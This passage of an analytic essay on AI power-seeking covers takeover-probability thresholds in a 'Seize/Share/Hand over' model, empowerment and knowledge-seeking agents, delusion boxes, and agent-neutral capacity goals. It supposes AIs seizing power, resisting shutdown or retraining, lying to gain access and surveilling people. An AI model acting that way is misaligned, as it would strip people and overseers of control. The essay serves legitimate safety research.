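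All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every pair could always predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose. A version of his proof with ten outcomes compares two positions, "Veto" and "Boost". At "Veto", the agent can rule out one outcome, which makes the other nine equally likely. At "Boost", it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, which leaves each of the others at 1/12.

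| Agent | Expected utility of "Veto" | Expected utility of "Boost" |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the one good outcome. The assumptions about random goals do not determine which kind of agent is more common. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, we cannot say which position gives it more of the kind of power that would predict its choice.

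This matters less for an agent close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power gives every expected-utility maximiser the best result it could have, whether it is easy or hard to please, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Instrumental convergence is therefore more informative about an AI with a real chance of dominating the world than about one with many strong rivals. Among rivals, seeking power is risky and can require an agent to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet life. An AI may not seek even absolute power if it already expects to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it.

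### From pursuit to catastrophe

An AI could pursue power without taking any from people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could change the toppings just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when agents want different things and won't give way, power depends at least partly on who prevails. An AI that wants the same land and electricity as people would be in this position.

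Catastrophic Goal Pursuit also requires the AI to accept humanity's permanent disempowerment in exchange for power. Thorstad observes that most people want a salary, few would rob a bank and hardly anyone wants total control of humanity. The usual reason given for expecting AIs to be different is that they will be misaligned, but any AI with goals people would not want it to have is misaligned, including one that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

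Thorstad thinks the argument only works if the AI's goals have a much more severe flaw. One candidate is "catastrophic underweighting", in which the AI cares far too little about some kinds of disempowerment. Another is "rapid swamping", in which the AI values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm to people. The paperclip maximiser is an extreme case of underweighting, since it gives human power no weight.

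Thorstad doubts that developers will deploy such agents. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to run medical trials. When Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand unstated limits on an instruction, but weak evidence about what an AI would do if it could gain a great deal by violating them.

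### Carlsmith's prerequisites

Carlsmith, whose 2021 report contains a leading version of the argument for catastrophe, now thinks that he left the appeal to instrumental convergence too vague. In the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to "go rogue", by which he means seeking power in problematic and unintended ways:

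- Agency: the AI can make plans and judge them by some criteria, its plans drive its behaviour, it follows them through, and it considers plans that involve going rogue.
- Motivation: the AI cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. Extra computing power might help an AI with a coding task, but if the task is due in ten minutes it may have no time to steal any.
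- Incentive: all things considered, the AI prefers its best rogue option to its best alternative.

Carlsmith expects AIs to meet the agency and motivation conditions by default, or come close, because companies want AIs that can design experiments or help a business grow over several years. He is much less sure that AIs will meet the incentives condition.

To analyse incentives, Carlsmith considers an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about 10 million dollars. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her job and salary, and on how much she wants the money if taking it means living on the run. It also depends on how much she minds lying and stealing, how badly she wants to avoid getting caught, and how likely she is to succeed. Carlsmith calls the first four factors, when applied to an AI, satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion.

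Developers can reduce the risk of an AI takeover without giving the AI perfect goals or making takeover impossible. They can shape what the AI wants, what options it has, or both. Societies reduce theft in the same way, by making it difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

### The takeover threshold

The three-plan example shows how these factors combine. The paperclip maximiser has 50 units of capacity under "Share". If it seizes power, it ends up with 90 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Suppose that its output equals its capacity and that its chance of success is *p*. It then prefers "Seize" when

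90 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) > 50

This is true when *p* is greater than 50/90, or about 0.56. In general, the threshold is (peaceful result − result of failure) / (result of success − result of failure). Changes to the example move it up or down:

| Change to the example | Threshold for seizing power |
|---|---|
| No change | 50/90, about 0.56 |
| Cooperation gives the AI 10 more units, which it would lose by attempting a seizure | 60/90, about 0.67 |
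| Cooperation gives the AI 30 more units, which it would lose by attempting a seizure | 80/90, about 0.89 |
| The AI receives 10 more units, which it would keep after a successful seizure | 60/100, or 0.60 |
| A failed seizure leaves the AI with 10 units | 40/80, or 0.50 |
| The AI dislikes what a seizure involves as much as losing 20 paperclips | 70/90, about 0.78 |
| People withdraw "Share", so the only alternative is "Hand over" | 0 |

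Better peaceful options raise the threshold most when they depend on continued cooperation. Ten units from trade with people raise it to 0.67, while ten units that the AI could keep after a takeover raise it only to 0.60. Extra resources of its own might also improve the AI's chance of success, an effect the table leaves out. In the last row, "Hand over" is the only alternative, so the paperclip maximiser has nothing to lose and seizes power however small its chance of success.

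How fast output grows with capacity made no difference when a seizure was certain to succeed, but it matters once the seizure can fail. If output equals the square root of capacity, the original threshold rises from 0.56 to about 0.75, because the first 50 units add more output per unit than the next 40. If output equals the square of capacity, the threshold falls to about 0.31. Both goals are unbounded, and a bounded goal can raise the threshold further.

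### When takeover is easy

The best argument for expecting takeover by default uses this kind of calculation and depends on a high chance of success. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let an AI dominate the world completely. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version, in which a superintelligent AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure. If it had an inhibition against lying, for example, it could probably find a method that didn't require lying. It would then need only a slight preference for ruling the world over its best peaceful option.

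In the three-plan example, an AI with a 99 per cent chance of success can expect 89.1 units from seizing power, so it would do so even if "Share" gave it 89. Easy takeover thus closes much of the gap between Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for an AI with this kind of goal. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power supports this conclusion. Thorstad's objection still applies to an AI that gives enough weight to what people would lose, since such an AI could decline to take over even if it were certain to succeed.

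Carlsmith also questions whether inhibitions would be easy to get around. If developers could reliably instil aversions to manipulation, hacking and takeover, an AI might have few routes to power left. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if capabilities rose very quickly, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Many slightly weaker AIs would already exist by then, some guarding the new system and others working for its developer's competitors.

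That protection depends on the weaker AIs, which might help the new system or go rogue separately. Helping would be less attractive to them because AIs with different goals would have to divide whatever they seized. In the three-plan example, two AIs with equal claims would each get 45 of the 90 units, so an AI that already had 50 under "Share" would do better to refuse.

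## The agent's own control or knowledge as the goal

The paperclip maximiser in the three-plan example seeks power only because power helps it make paperclips. An AI could instead seek control for its own sake, or seek to know as much as possible. Researchers have written both goals as formulas and studied how agents with these goals behave, mostly in small simulated worlds. The most studied versions of both goals are agent-relative, because they refer to what one particular agent can do or has learned.

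### Empowerment

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced empowerment while looking for a quantity shared by money, high status among chimpanzees and a mobile position in the board game Othello, all of which widen the range of things one could do next. The paper's rule of thumb for an agent that doesn't know what to do is to keep its options open. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

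Bostrom similarly argues that resources help with most goals. *Agent-centric learning* (Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2025) makes the connection explicit and presents empowerment as a measure of how well prepared an agent is for goals it does not yet have. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has as its terminal goal something that many other agents would want as a means to their own goals.

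The definition comes from information theory, which studies how much a receiver can learn about a sender's message when the channel between them may distort it. Here the agent is at both ends of the channel. Its actions are the message, and its later observations are what arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest amount of information, in bits, that the agent could send to its own future sensors:

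Empowerment = max over p(*a*) of I(A; S)

I(A; S) = Σ p(*a*) × p(*s* | *a*) × log₂ [p(*s* | *a*) / p(*s*)]

In these formulas, *a* is an action or a sequence of actions, and *s* is what the agent observes afterwards. The world determines p(*s* | *a*), the probability of each observation after each action. The agent can vary p(*a*), the probability that it chooses each action. The resulting overall probability of each observation is p(*s*). The sum runs over all pairs of actions and observations. The mutual information, I(A; S), is the uncertainty about what the agent will observe minus the uncertainty that remains once its actions are known.

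If every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. For example, an agent on a square grid might observe its own position and be able to stay where it is or move one step in any of four directions. From an open cell it can reach five cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into a wall and leave the agent where it was, so it can reach only three cells. Its empowerment there is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so an empowerment maximiser would leave the corner.

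Empowerment depends on how reliably an agent can produce outcomes, as well as how many it can produce. An agent that can turn a lamp on or off and see the result has 1 bit of empowerment. If faulty wiring reverses the result one time in ten, the agent has only about 0.53 bits, and if it does so half the time, the agent has none. Empowerment depends only on what the agent could do, so an empowerment maximiser has a reason to make sure it can switch the lamp, but no reason to switch it.

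### What empowerment-driven agents did

Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the grid and calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps. Without the box, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can both push and see raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can bring about about 221 combinations of its position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, its empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere. Influence that the agent cannot observe adds nothing to its empowerment, so an AI with this goal would have reason to monitor more of the world as well as control more of it.

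In a maze of 100 cells, the cells with the highest empowerment tended to be those with the shortest average distance to all the others, even though the calculation covered only the next few steps. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, cite experiments in which maximising empowerment alone kept a pendulum, a bicycle and a marine vehicle upright. An upright pendulum can fall either way, so the agent has more options than when the pendulum hangs down.

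Self-preservation follows from the definition of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues suggest representing an agent's death by assuming that all its actions have the same effect from then on, which reduces its empowerment to zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, placed agents without an assigned task in a three-dimensional world of blocks modelled on the game Minecraft. Agents with different bodies rebuilt the world in recognisably different ways, and they dealt with hazards to survive and to reach more of the world.

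These results show that an agent can protect itself and reshape its surroundings without any goal beyond keeping its options open. The worlds were tiny and contained no people, so the results are weak evidence about what a capable AI would do to anyone who got in its way.

### Other agents in the same world

When agents share an environment, each one's actions affect what the others can do. Salge and colleagues' 2013 review describes simulations by Philippe Capdepuy and his co-workers. In some settings, one agent could gain empowerment only at another's expense, but in others every agent ended up with a lot of it while maximising only its own. One group of agents could sense only how crowded their surroundings were. They needed neighbours, because empty space looks the same everywhere, but also room to move, and they settled into patterns that gave them some of both.

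The lamp example suggests how an empowerment maximiser would treat people. Someone who interferes with the lamp at random has the same effect as the faulty wiring, so the agent would gain by keeping that person away. Someone who always does the opposite of what the agent did does not reduce its empowerment, because the agent can still produce either result. Someone who works a second lamp on the agent's instructions doubles its empowerment to 2 bits, because the agent can then produce four combinations of lights. An agent with this goal would therefore favour people who are obedient or at least predictable, and would have a reason to restrain those who act on their own plans.

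A designer could change this by changing whose empowerment counts. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) mentions coupled empowerment maximisation, a policy that researchers have proposed as a drive to support or oppose other agents.

### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent in the middle of a sealed room of nine cells can reach five cells in one step, the same number as in an open field. If it looks only one step ahead, it has no reason to prefer the field. Over five steps, it could reach all nine cells of the room (3.17 bits) or 61 cells of the field (5.93 bits). For the same reason, an AI that looked only minutes ahead would not be drawn to a takeover that needed years.

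Empowerment is hard to compute over long horizons. An agent with five actions has almost 10 million possible ten-step sequences, which is one reason researchers use approximations. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes a reinforcement learning reward based on empowerment over several steps.

A very long horizon can make empowerment the same everywhere. In the maze of 100 cells, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead could reach any cell from any other, so its empowerment is about 6.64 bits wherever it stands. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one position to another. An AI that could already bring about everything it was able to observe would gain nothing from further conquest unless it acquired new sensors, but it would still resist losing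 the control it had.

The same effect occurs if the agent can sense every action it has taken. Each of the 3,125 possible sequences of five steps then produces a different observation, which gives the agent about 11.6 bits, almost twice what it gets from moving around the open grid. An empowerment maximiser that could choose its own sensors might therefore raise its score by recording its actions. Designers can prevent this by fixing which observations count. If they don't, the agent may lose interest in controlling the outside world, but it will still want to protect the record and get more storage for it.

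### Control and the three plans

Suppose each unit of capacity in the three-plan example lets the AI operate one more independent switch. With *n* switches it can produce 2ⁿ combinations, so its empowerment in bits equals its capacity. "Seize" gives it 90 bits if it succeeds, "Share" gives it 50 and "Hand over" gives it none. The AI therefore seizes power if its chance of success is above 0.56, like the paperclip maximiser whose output equals its capacity.

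If each unit of capacity instead adds one state that the AI can bring about, 90 units are worth 6.49 bits and 50 are worth 5.64. The threshold rises to about 0.87, because nearly doubling the number of options adds less than one bit. Under either assumption, the AI chooses "Seize" if success is certain, and "Hand over" is never better than "Share".

An empowerment maximiser's goal is power itself, at least in the sense of reliable influence over what it observes. This matters when people try to bargain with it. Suppose a successful seizure of power would bring a paperclip maximiser 90 paperclips, and people offer to produce 100 if it hands over everything it has. It would accept if it trusted them. An empowerment maximiser would refuse any offer that left it with less control, although it might cooperate with people to gain more.

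It would also be bad at tasks, because finishing one often means giving up other options. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore propose goal-directed empowerment, in which an agent keeps as much empowerment as it can while still earning a required average reward. They suggest this helps when an agent's tasks change often and without warning. This also gives a capable AI a reason to gather more control than its present task needs, so developers who want a robust assistant might unintentionally make power part of its goal.

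### Curiosity as compression progress

An agent can also seek control over what it knows. Zhou and colleagues propose measuring how many different forms an agent could reliably give its own knowledge. In their Minecraft example, an agent that maximises ordinary empowerment might put all its resources into a wooden fortress suited to one forest. An agent that maximises their measure would concentrate on learning building techniques that it could also use in a desert.

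A more direct approach is to reward learning. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber bases curiosity on compression. The better an agent can predict its data, the fewer bits it needs to store them, so a drop in the number of bits means that it has found a pattern. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, gives a formula of this kind, which in simplified form is:

Reward = L(old model, data) − L(new model, data)

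L is the number of bits the model needs to encode the data, and the agent's reward is the number of bits its latest update saves on the same data. Suppose the agent sees a thousand digits that alternate between 0 and 1. If its model at first treats both digits as equally likely, it needs 1,000 bits to encode them. Once the model has learned the pattern, it needs almost none, so the agent has earned nearly 1,000 bits of reward in total and can gain almost no more from those digits. A thousand coin flips earn the agent nothing, because no model can shorten them. This kind of curiosity draws an agent to things it can still learn, and away from noise and what it already knows.

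### Knowledge-seeking agents

Laurent Orseau and colleagues studied curiosity in more idealised "knowledge-seeking agents". These are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives simpler programs more initial weight. No real computer could run AIXI, but researchers use it to study what agents would do with unlimited computation.

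Orseau's first version seeks observations that it finds hard to predict. A later version, which Orseau and co-authors proposed in 2013, maximises information gain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as the agent's uncertainty before an observation minus its uncertainty afterwards:

Information gain = H(before) − H(after), where H = −Σ *w* × log₂ *w*

Here *w* is the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis about its environment, and the sum is over all hypotheses. With four equally likely hypotheses, H is 2 bits. An experiment that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. Some observations leave the agent less certain, so it chooses the plan with the highest expected gain up to some future time.

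The two versions respond differently to a fair coin. The first seeks it out because the next flip is as unpredictable as a two-outcome event can be. But if all four hypotheses agree that the coin is fair, the result leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the information gain is zero. *AIXIjs* (2017) reports a test in which a source of random noise was placed next to the agents' starting point in a grid world. Two agents that sought unpredictable observations stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly, while the agent that maximised information gain ignored it and explored normally.

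### Why false observations teach nothing

Agents with other goals may cheat by changing what they observe. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", a device that an agent can program to alter its observations before they arrive. They compare four kinds of agent:

| What the agent seeks | What it does with the delusion box |
|---|---|
| Reward | Gives itself the maximum reward at every step |
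| A goal defined in terms of its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge | Avoids using the box constantly |

The knowledge-seeking agent might occasionally use the box, for example to find out how it works. But because the agent wrote the box's program, it cannot learn from the output which hypothesis about the outside world is true. If it programs the box to show a red sky, all its hypotheses predict that it will see red, whatever colour the sky really is, so its information gain is zero. The box also blocks observations the agent might have learned from.

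Ring and Orseau use the earlier version of the knowledge-seeking agent and describe their arguments as informal and not all rigorously proved. The argument works at least as well for information gain, since even a box that produced random noise would teach the agent nothing. But it assumes that the agent knows what the box does and judges its plans by its present beliefs.

The result applies only to self-deception. A knowledge-seeking agent with no reason to deceive itself might still lie to people, for example to get access to a laboratory.

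Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box now behaves as if its only goal were to survive, because it can get the maximum reward as long as its program stays intact. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive and becomes more cautious, but it has to keep investigating the world to achieve its goal.

### Power as a means to knowledge

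An agent that wants more knowledge will often also want a greater ability to act. Csaky argues that if poor sensors, weak actuators or a lack of computing power limit how fast an agent learns, it should spend resources on whichever limits it most, as long as the improvement is worth the resources. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, similarly propose that exploration increases an agent's empowerment, which in turn makes further exploration possible.

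The connection between prediction and control can fail. Csaky presents it as a hypothesis to test and allows for environments that are easy to predict but impossible to control. Astronomers, for instance, can predict eclipses centuries ahead but have no power over the Moon. Conversely, Salge and colleagues note that an empowerment maximiser can be satisfied in a place it knows little about, as long as it has plenty of options there, whereas a curious agent would want to explore.

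For a knowledge-seeking agent, power is a means to knowledge. The agent has reason to seek telescopes, laboratories, energy and computers only while it expects to learn more by having them. It would also accept knowledge from others, so if people shared all their discoveries, it could learn from their work without taking over their laboratories.

### Would a truth-seeking AI preserve humanity?

Elon Musk has proposed making AI safe by making it curious. When he launched his AI company xAI in 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the universe. He argued that an AI devoted to this would preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

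Information gain gives this argument some support. People are complicated, and destroying them would destroy evidence about biology, language and society that an AI might be unable to recreate. An AI that still expected to learn a lot from people would have reason to keep them alive.

But its interest would last only while it had more to learn. Some human behaviour may look random to the AI and so teach it nothing, like the noise in the grid world. The rest would become less informative as the AI's predictions improved. The AI would also compare what it could learn from people with what it could learn by using their land and energy for something else, such as a particle accelerator.

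Being interesting also doesn't protect anyone's freedom or welfare. Biologists who find mice interesting keep them in cages, infect them with diseases and dissect them. An AI that wanted to know how cities cope with famine might learn most by causing famines in some cities and leaving others as a control group. It might also be able to learn nearly everything it wanted to know about people from a small captive population and good records.

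The three-plan example shows how interesting people would have to be. Suppose the AI learns one unit of knowledge from each unit of its own capacity and *w* units from each unit of people's capacity, by studying them or reading their research. "Share" then brings it 50 + 50*w* units. A successful seizure brings it 90, and the other outcomes bring it nothing because they leave it no capacity to learn with.

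If *w* is 0, the AI, like the paperclip maximiser, seizes power whenever its chance of success is above 0.56. If *w* is 0.4, "Share" is worth 70 and the threshold rises to about 0.78. For the AI to choose "Share" even when a seizure is certain to succeed, *w* must exceed 0.8. The calculation also assumes that people teach the AI nothing after they lose their capacity. If it could learn 20 units from studying them in captivity, a successful seizure would be worth 110, and *w* would have to exceed 1.2.

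Musk's conclusion could therefore be right, but only if free people remain one of the best available sources of knowledge. His argument also assumes that developers can make understanding the universe an AI's terminal goal, but a company with that mission can still train an AI that has a different goal.

### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that separates understanding from agency. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system would have no goals of its own and would not choose actions in order to learn more. People could use it to help with research or to check other AIs, for example by blocking any action it rated too likely to cause harm.

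The prediction-seeking agent with the delusion box acts to make its predictions come true, so it prefers a world that is easy to predict. A Scientist AI, by contrast, might give a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow, but it would have no preference about whether it rained. In the three-plan example, it could estimate the results of "Share", "Seize" and "Hand over" for whoever asked, but it would not choose among them.

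It is uncertain whether developers can build such a system, because Bengio and colleagues offer only a research plan. One difficulty is that predictions can influence events. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead its customers to withdraw their money. If training rewarded a system for forecasts that came true after people had read them, the system might learn to prefer self-fulfilling forecasts, which would bring back something like a goal.

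People could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best serve some aim and then carrying out the answer. They would have a motive, since agents can run experiments and complete tasks by themselves. Csaky even argues that truly capable agents have to develop by acting in the physical world, under limits on energy and computing power. A Scientist AI removes the system's own goals as a source of power-seeking, but not the goals of the people who use it.

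## The world's capacity to predict and control as the goal

The world-capacity goal is to maximise the world's total capacity to predict and control events, whether that capacity belongs to people, to the AI or to other machines. By contrast, an empowerment maximiser wants control for itself, and a knowledge-seeking agent wants to do the learning itself. Because the world-capacity goal is agent-neutral, it seems to remove the most obvious motive for takeover, but it does so only under some ways of measuring capacity, and only while people use their resources well.

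### Goal system zero

The closest proposal is "goal system zero". Richard Hollerith put it forward on his own website and in comments on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where he wrote as Richard_Hollerith2. He starts from two agents with very different goals. One wants the agents in its region to have as many new experiences as possible, and the other wants as many gold atoms as possible. He expects their first moves to be the same:

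- They secure a supply of electricity and whatever else they need to keep running.
- They gain control over their own intelligence, for example by learning to rewrite their source code reliably.
- They look for other agents nearby, work out those agents' goals and strength, and negotiate where a conflict would leave everyone worse off.
- They check their model of reality and extend it, for example by finding out whether the laws of physics are the same 10 billion light years away.

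Hollerith's goal is that everyone should pursue these preparations as ends in themselves, rather than as means to the gold or the experiences. In 2008 a reader quoted a summary from his website that reduces the goal to two activities. The first is to make the "goal-implementing process" more secure and robust, which Hollerith thought would probably require vast computations and machines that leave Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second is to refine that process's model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology.

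This summary is circular as a definition, because the goal-implementing process is whatever carries out the goal, and the goal is to protect and inform that process. A sealed vault containing an accurate map of the stars might do well on both protection and information. To rule this out, the definition has to specify what the process should be able to do.

Hollerith mentions a writer called Garcia, who spent 30 years discussing the same ethical system with anyone who seemed sincere. The "prime ethic" in Garcia's *The Moral Society* (1971) is that each person must do their best to expand total awareness, which he measures by how far we can predict and control our physical, biological and social environment. He regards security and personal power as means to awareness, and wants people to choose awareness as an end in itself. He doesn't claim to prove that they should, because he thinks ultimate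 goals have no basis in logic.

Hollerith and Garcia leave some doubt about whose capacity counts. Hollerith asks everyone to maximise the abilities of the space, time, matter and energy under their own control. If each agent cares only about its own region, the goal is agent-relative, and two agents that follow it compete for territory. Garcia tells people to pursue awareness for themselves and for others, which is closer to the agent-neutral goal discussed here.

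Happiness has no value of its own under this goal. Hollerith objects that devoting a billion galaxies to fun would squander them just as much as devoting them to experiments in pain. He cares about the state in which reality "ends up". He adopted the goal in 1992 and later gave it up. Even while he held it, he thought its usefulness for other goals was a bad reason to value it for its own sake.

### Measuring prediction and control

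Garcia defines prediction as imagining events correctly before perceiving them. Information theory offers a way to score this, by comparing the probability that someone gave to an event in advance with how often such events happen anyway:

Predictive capacity = average of log₂ [q(*e*) / b(*e*)]

Here *e* is the event that happened, q(*e*) is the probability the forecaster gave it, and b(*e*) is its base rate. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who is 90 per cent sure each day, and right nine times in ten, scores about 0.53 bits a day. A forecaster who is 99 per cent sure but right only half the time scores about −2.3 bits a day. The negative score fits Garcia's view that illusions of knowledge cancel out real knowledge.

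The comparison with a base rate matters because an AI whose only goal was for its forecasts to come true could do very well by making the world dull. A universe of nothing but giant black holes, Hollerith's example of matter that can never become anything interesting, would be easy to forecast. Under the formula, an event that was bound to happen has a base rate of 1, so foreseeing it earns 0 bits.

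Garcia defines control as deliberately causing a set of events that one has predicted. A modified version of the channel capacity used to define empowerment can measure this control. Empowerment counts only effects that the agent itself can observe, but a goal about the whole world could also count effects that someone else observes, such as when one person switches on a lamp and another sees it.

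One person's control can conflict with another's ability to predict. Suppose Anna controls a street lamp, which is on half the time, and Ben wants to know in advance whether it will be on tonight. If Anna decides freely each evening, she has 1 bit of control and Ben can predict nothing. If she has to follow a published timetable, Ben gains 1 bit of prediction and she loses her control. If she decides each morning and tells Ben, she keeps her control and he can still predict the lamp. Ben could predict it equally well by reading her decision in her diary, so an AI with this goal would have a reason to put people under surveillance even if it never interfered with them.

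The goal also needs a rule for weighing the two capacities against each other. Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources, and each unit produces one unit of prediction or one of control. If total capacity is the sum, every split is equally good. If control takes twice as many resources, the AI should put everything into prediction. Garcia instead measures awareness as the volume of a solid with physical, biological and social dimensions, so someone who knows a great deal about only one dimension has almost no total awareness. Dimensions of 4, 4 and 4 give a volume of 64, while 10, 1 and 1 give only 10, although both sets add up to 12. If one multiplies prediction by control in the same way, a system that can predict everything but control nothing scores zero, and the best split in the first example is 5 units of each, for a total of 25.

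Deciding which events count is harder. Garcia assumes that all units of knowledge are equally valuable and that all parts of the environment are equally important to predict and control. But someone who can switch each of a thousand lamps on or off has 1,000 bits of control, while someone who can decide whether a pandemic happens has 1 bit. An AI can set each of the 8 trillion bits in a terabyte of computer memory as it likes. If every event counts equally, the easiest way to increase the world's capacity to predict and control is probably to build more memory.

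A designer could count only the events that matter to people, but the goal would then depend on what people want. It would lose the simplicity that appealed to Hollerith, who prefers very few terminal values and applies Occam's razor to values as well as to factual beliefs.

A measure in bits is also not neutral between the goals that capacity might serve. In Tarsney's example with ten outcomes, the channel capacity is about 0.152 bits at "Veto" and 0.133 bits at "Boost". A world-capacity maximiser that used this measure would therefore prefer people to have "Veto", even if they were all hard to please and so better off with "Boost".

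### Adding up several agents

Even with an agreed measure of one agent's capacity, the joint capacity of several agents may not equal the sum of their individual capacities. Suppose Anna and Ben are at opposite ends of a staircase, and each has a switch that toggles the same lamp. If Ben leaves his switch alone, Anna can decide whether the lamp is on, so she has a capacity of 1 bit. Ben also has 1 bit if Anna leaves her switch alone. But together they can still only turn the lamp on or off, so their joint capacity is 1 bit, not 2.

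Anna has no control if Ben flips his switch at random, and Ben has none if Anna acts at random. The world therefore contains 2 bits of control, 1 bit or none, depending on the counting method.

Adding separate capacities can also give too low a total. Suppose a vault opens only if Anna and Ben both turn their keys. Neither can open it while the other does nothing, but together they can decide whether it opens.

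| Arrangement | Sum of separate capacities, each with the other passive | Sum of separate capacities, each with the other acting at random | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has their own lamp | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Two switches work one lamp | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Two keys open one vault | 0 bits | 0.64 bits | 1 bit |

The same is true of knowledge. Two people with copies of the same weather forecast can predict no more together than either can alone. But if one has a message in an unbreakable code and the other has the key, they can read it only together.

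An AI would act differently depending on how it counts control. If it adds up what each agent could control while the others are passive, it can raise the total by connecting a thousand switches to one lamp and giving each switch to a copy of itself. The total would then be 1,000 bits, even though the lamp can still only be on or off.

Joint capacity avoids this mistake, but it is calculated as if everyone were one team following one plan. Two countries at war could have an enormous joint capacity even if each used most of its own capacity to frustrate the other. Joint capacity also doesn't depend on how people divide their power. If Anna took Ben's switch or his key, their joint capacity would still be 1 bit. If each had their own lamp and she took his, it would still be 2 bits. An AI that maximises joint capacity therefore has no reason to leave Ben in control of anything, unless he uses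 his share better than anyone else could.

The third method, which takes account of what others actually do, gives the AI a reason to stop people getting in each other's way. When Anna and Ben both flip their switches at random, locking Ben's switch raises the total from 0 to 1 bit. They could instead control the lamp on alternate nights, which would give them half a bit each on average. The total is the same, so the AI would have no preference between an agreement and a lock, and would choose whichever was easier to set up.

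Garcia hoped that people, machines and shared knowledge would join into a "Moral Society" that was more aware than the sum of its parts and in which everyone stayed free. The vault example shows how a group can do more than its members can separately, but it doesn't require the members to stay free, because one person with both keys could also open the vault.

### How the goal differs from ordinary power-seeking

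Hollerith's terminal goal is something that agents with other goals pursue as a means, so a world-capacity maximiser would at first behave much like a paperclip maximiser. Their behaviour would later differ because the paperclip maximiser wants capacity only to make paperclips.

P₂B, a slogan from online discussions of instrumental convergence, is short for "Plan to P₂B Better". The acronym contains itself because a good plan usually includes steps that improve later planning, such as getting more computers, learning more and recruiting allies, and the later plans include such steps too. But for an ordinary agent, "better" means better for its own goal. A paperclip maximiser gains from a cleverer planner that also wants paperclips, and could lose everything to one that wants diamonds. A world-capacity maximiser has a reason to welcome either planner.

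| | Paperclip maximiser | World-capacity maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Stays active if this leads to more paperclips | Stays active if this leads to more capacity in the world |
| Goal preservation | Wants its successors to want paperclips | Wants its successors to build up capacity and not use it up, whatever else they want |
| Resources | Wants them to go to whoever will make the most paperclips | Wants them to go to whoever will get the most capacity from them |
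| Replacement by a more capable agent | Accepts it if the other agent will make more paperclips | Accepts it if the other agent will add more to the total and keep it up |
| Spending power | Eventually turns its power into paperclips | Gives up capacity only to gain more |

Neither agent values survival for its own sake. A world-capacity maximiser would let people switch it off if another system could do more with its hardware. But it would resist if they planned to leave the hardware idle or replace the agent with a weaker system they trusted more. A company that withdraws an AI for safety reasons is probably doing one or the other.

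Other agents' goals still matter to a world-capacity maximiser, because those goals determine what the agents will do with their capacity. Suppose a rival could take over from it and hold 200 units of capacity for ten years, after which the rival would turn all its machines into paperclips and leave nothing. If the first AI stays in charge, it can keep 100 units going indefinitely. The better choice depends on how the goal treats time:

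- If only the highest level ever reached counts, the AI should hand over, because 200 is more than 100.
- If capacity counts in every year, the rival's 200 units over ten years come to 2,000. The AI passes that total after 20 years, so it should stay in charge if it looks further ahead than that.
- If only the final state counts, as for Hollerith, it should stay in charge.

Under the last rule, if the universe eventually runs out of usable energy, every plan ends with no capacity to predict and control, so the goal gives no reason to prefer one plan to another.

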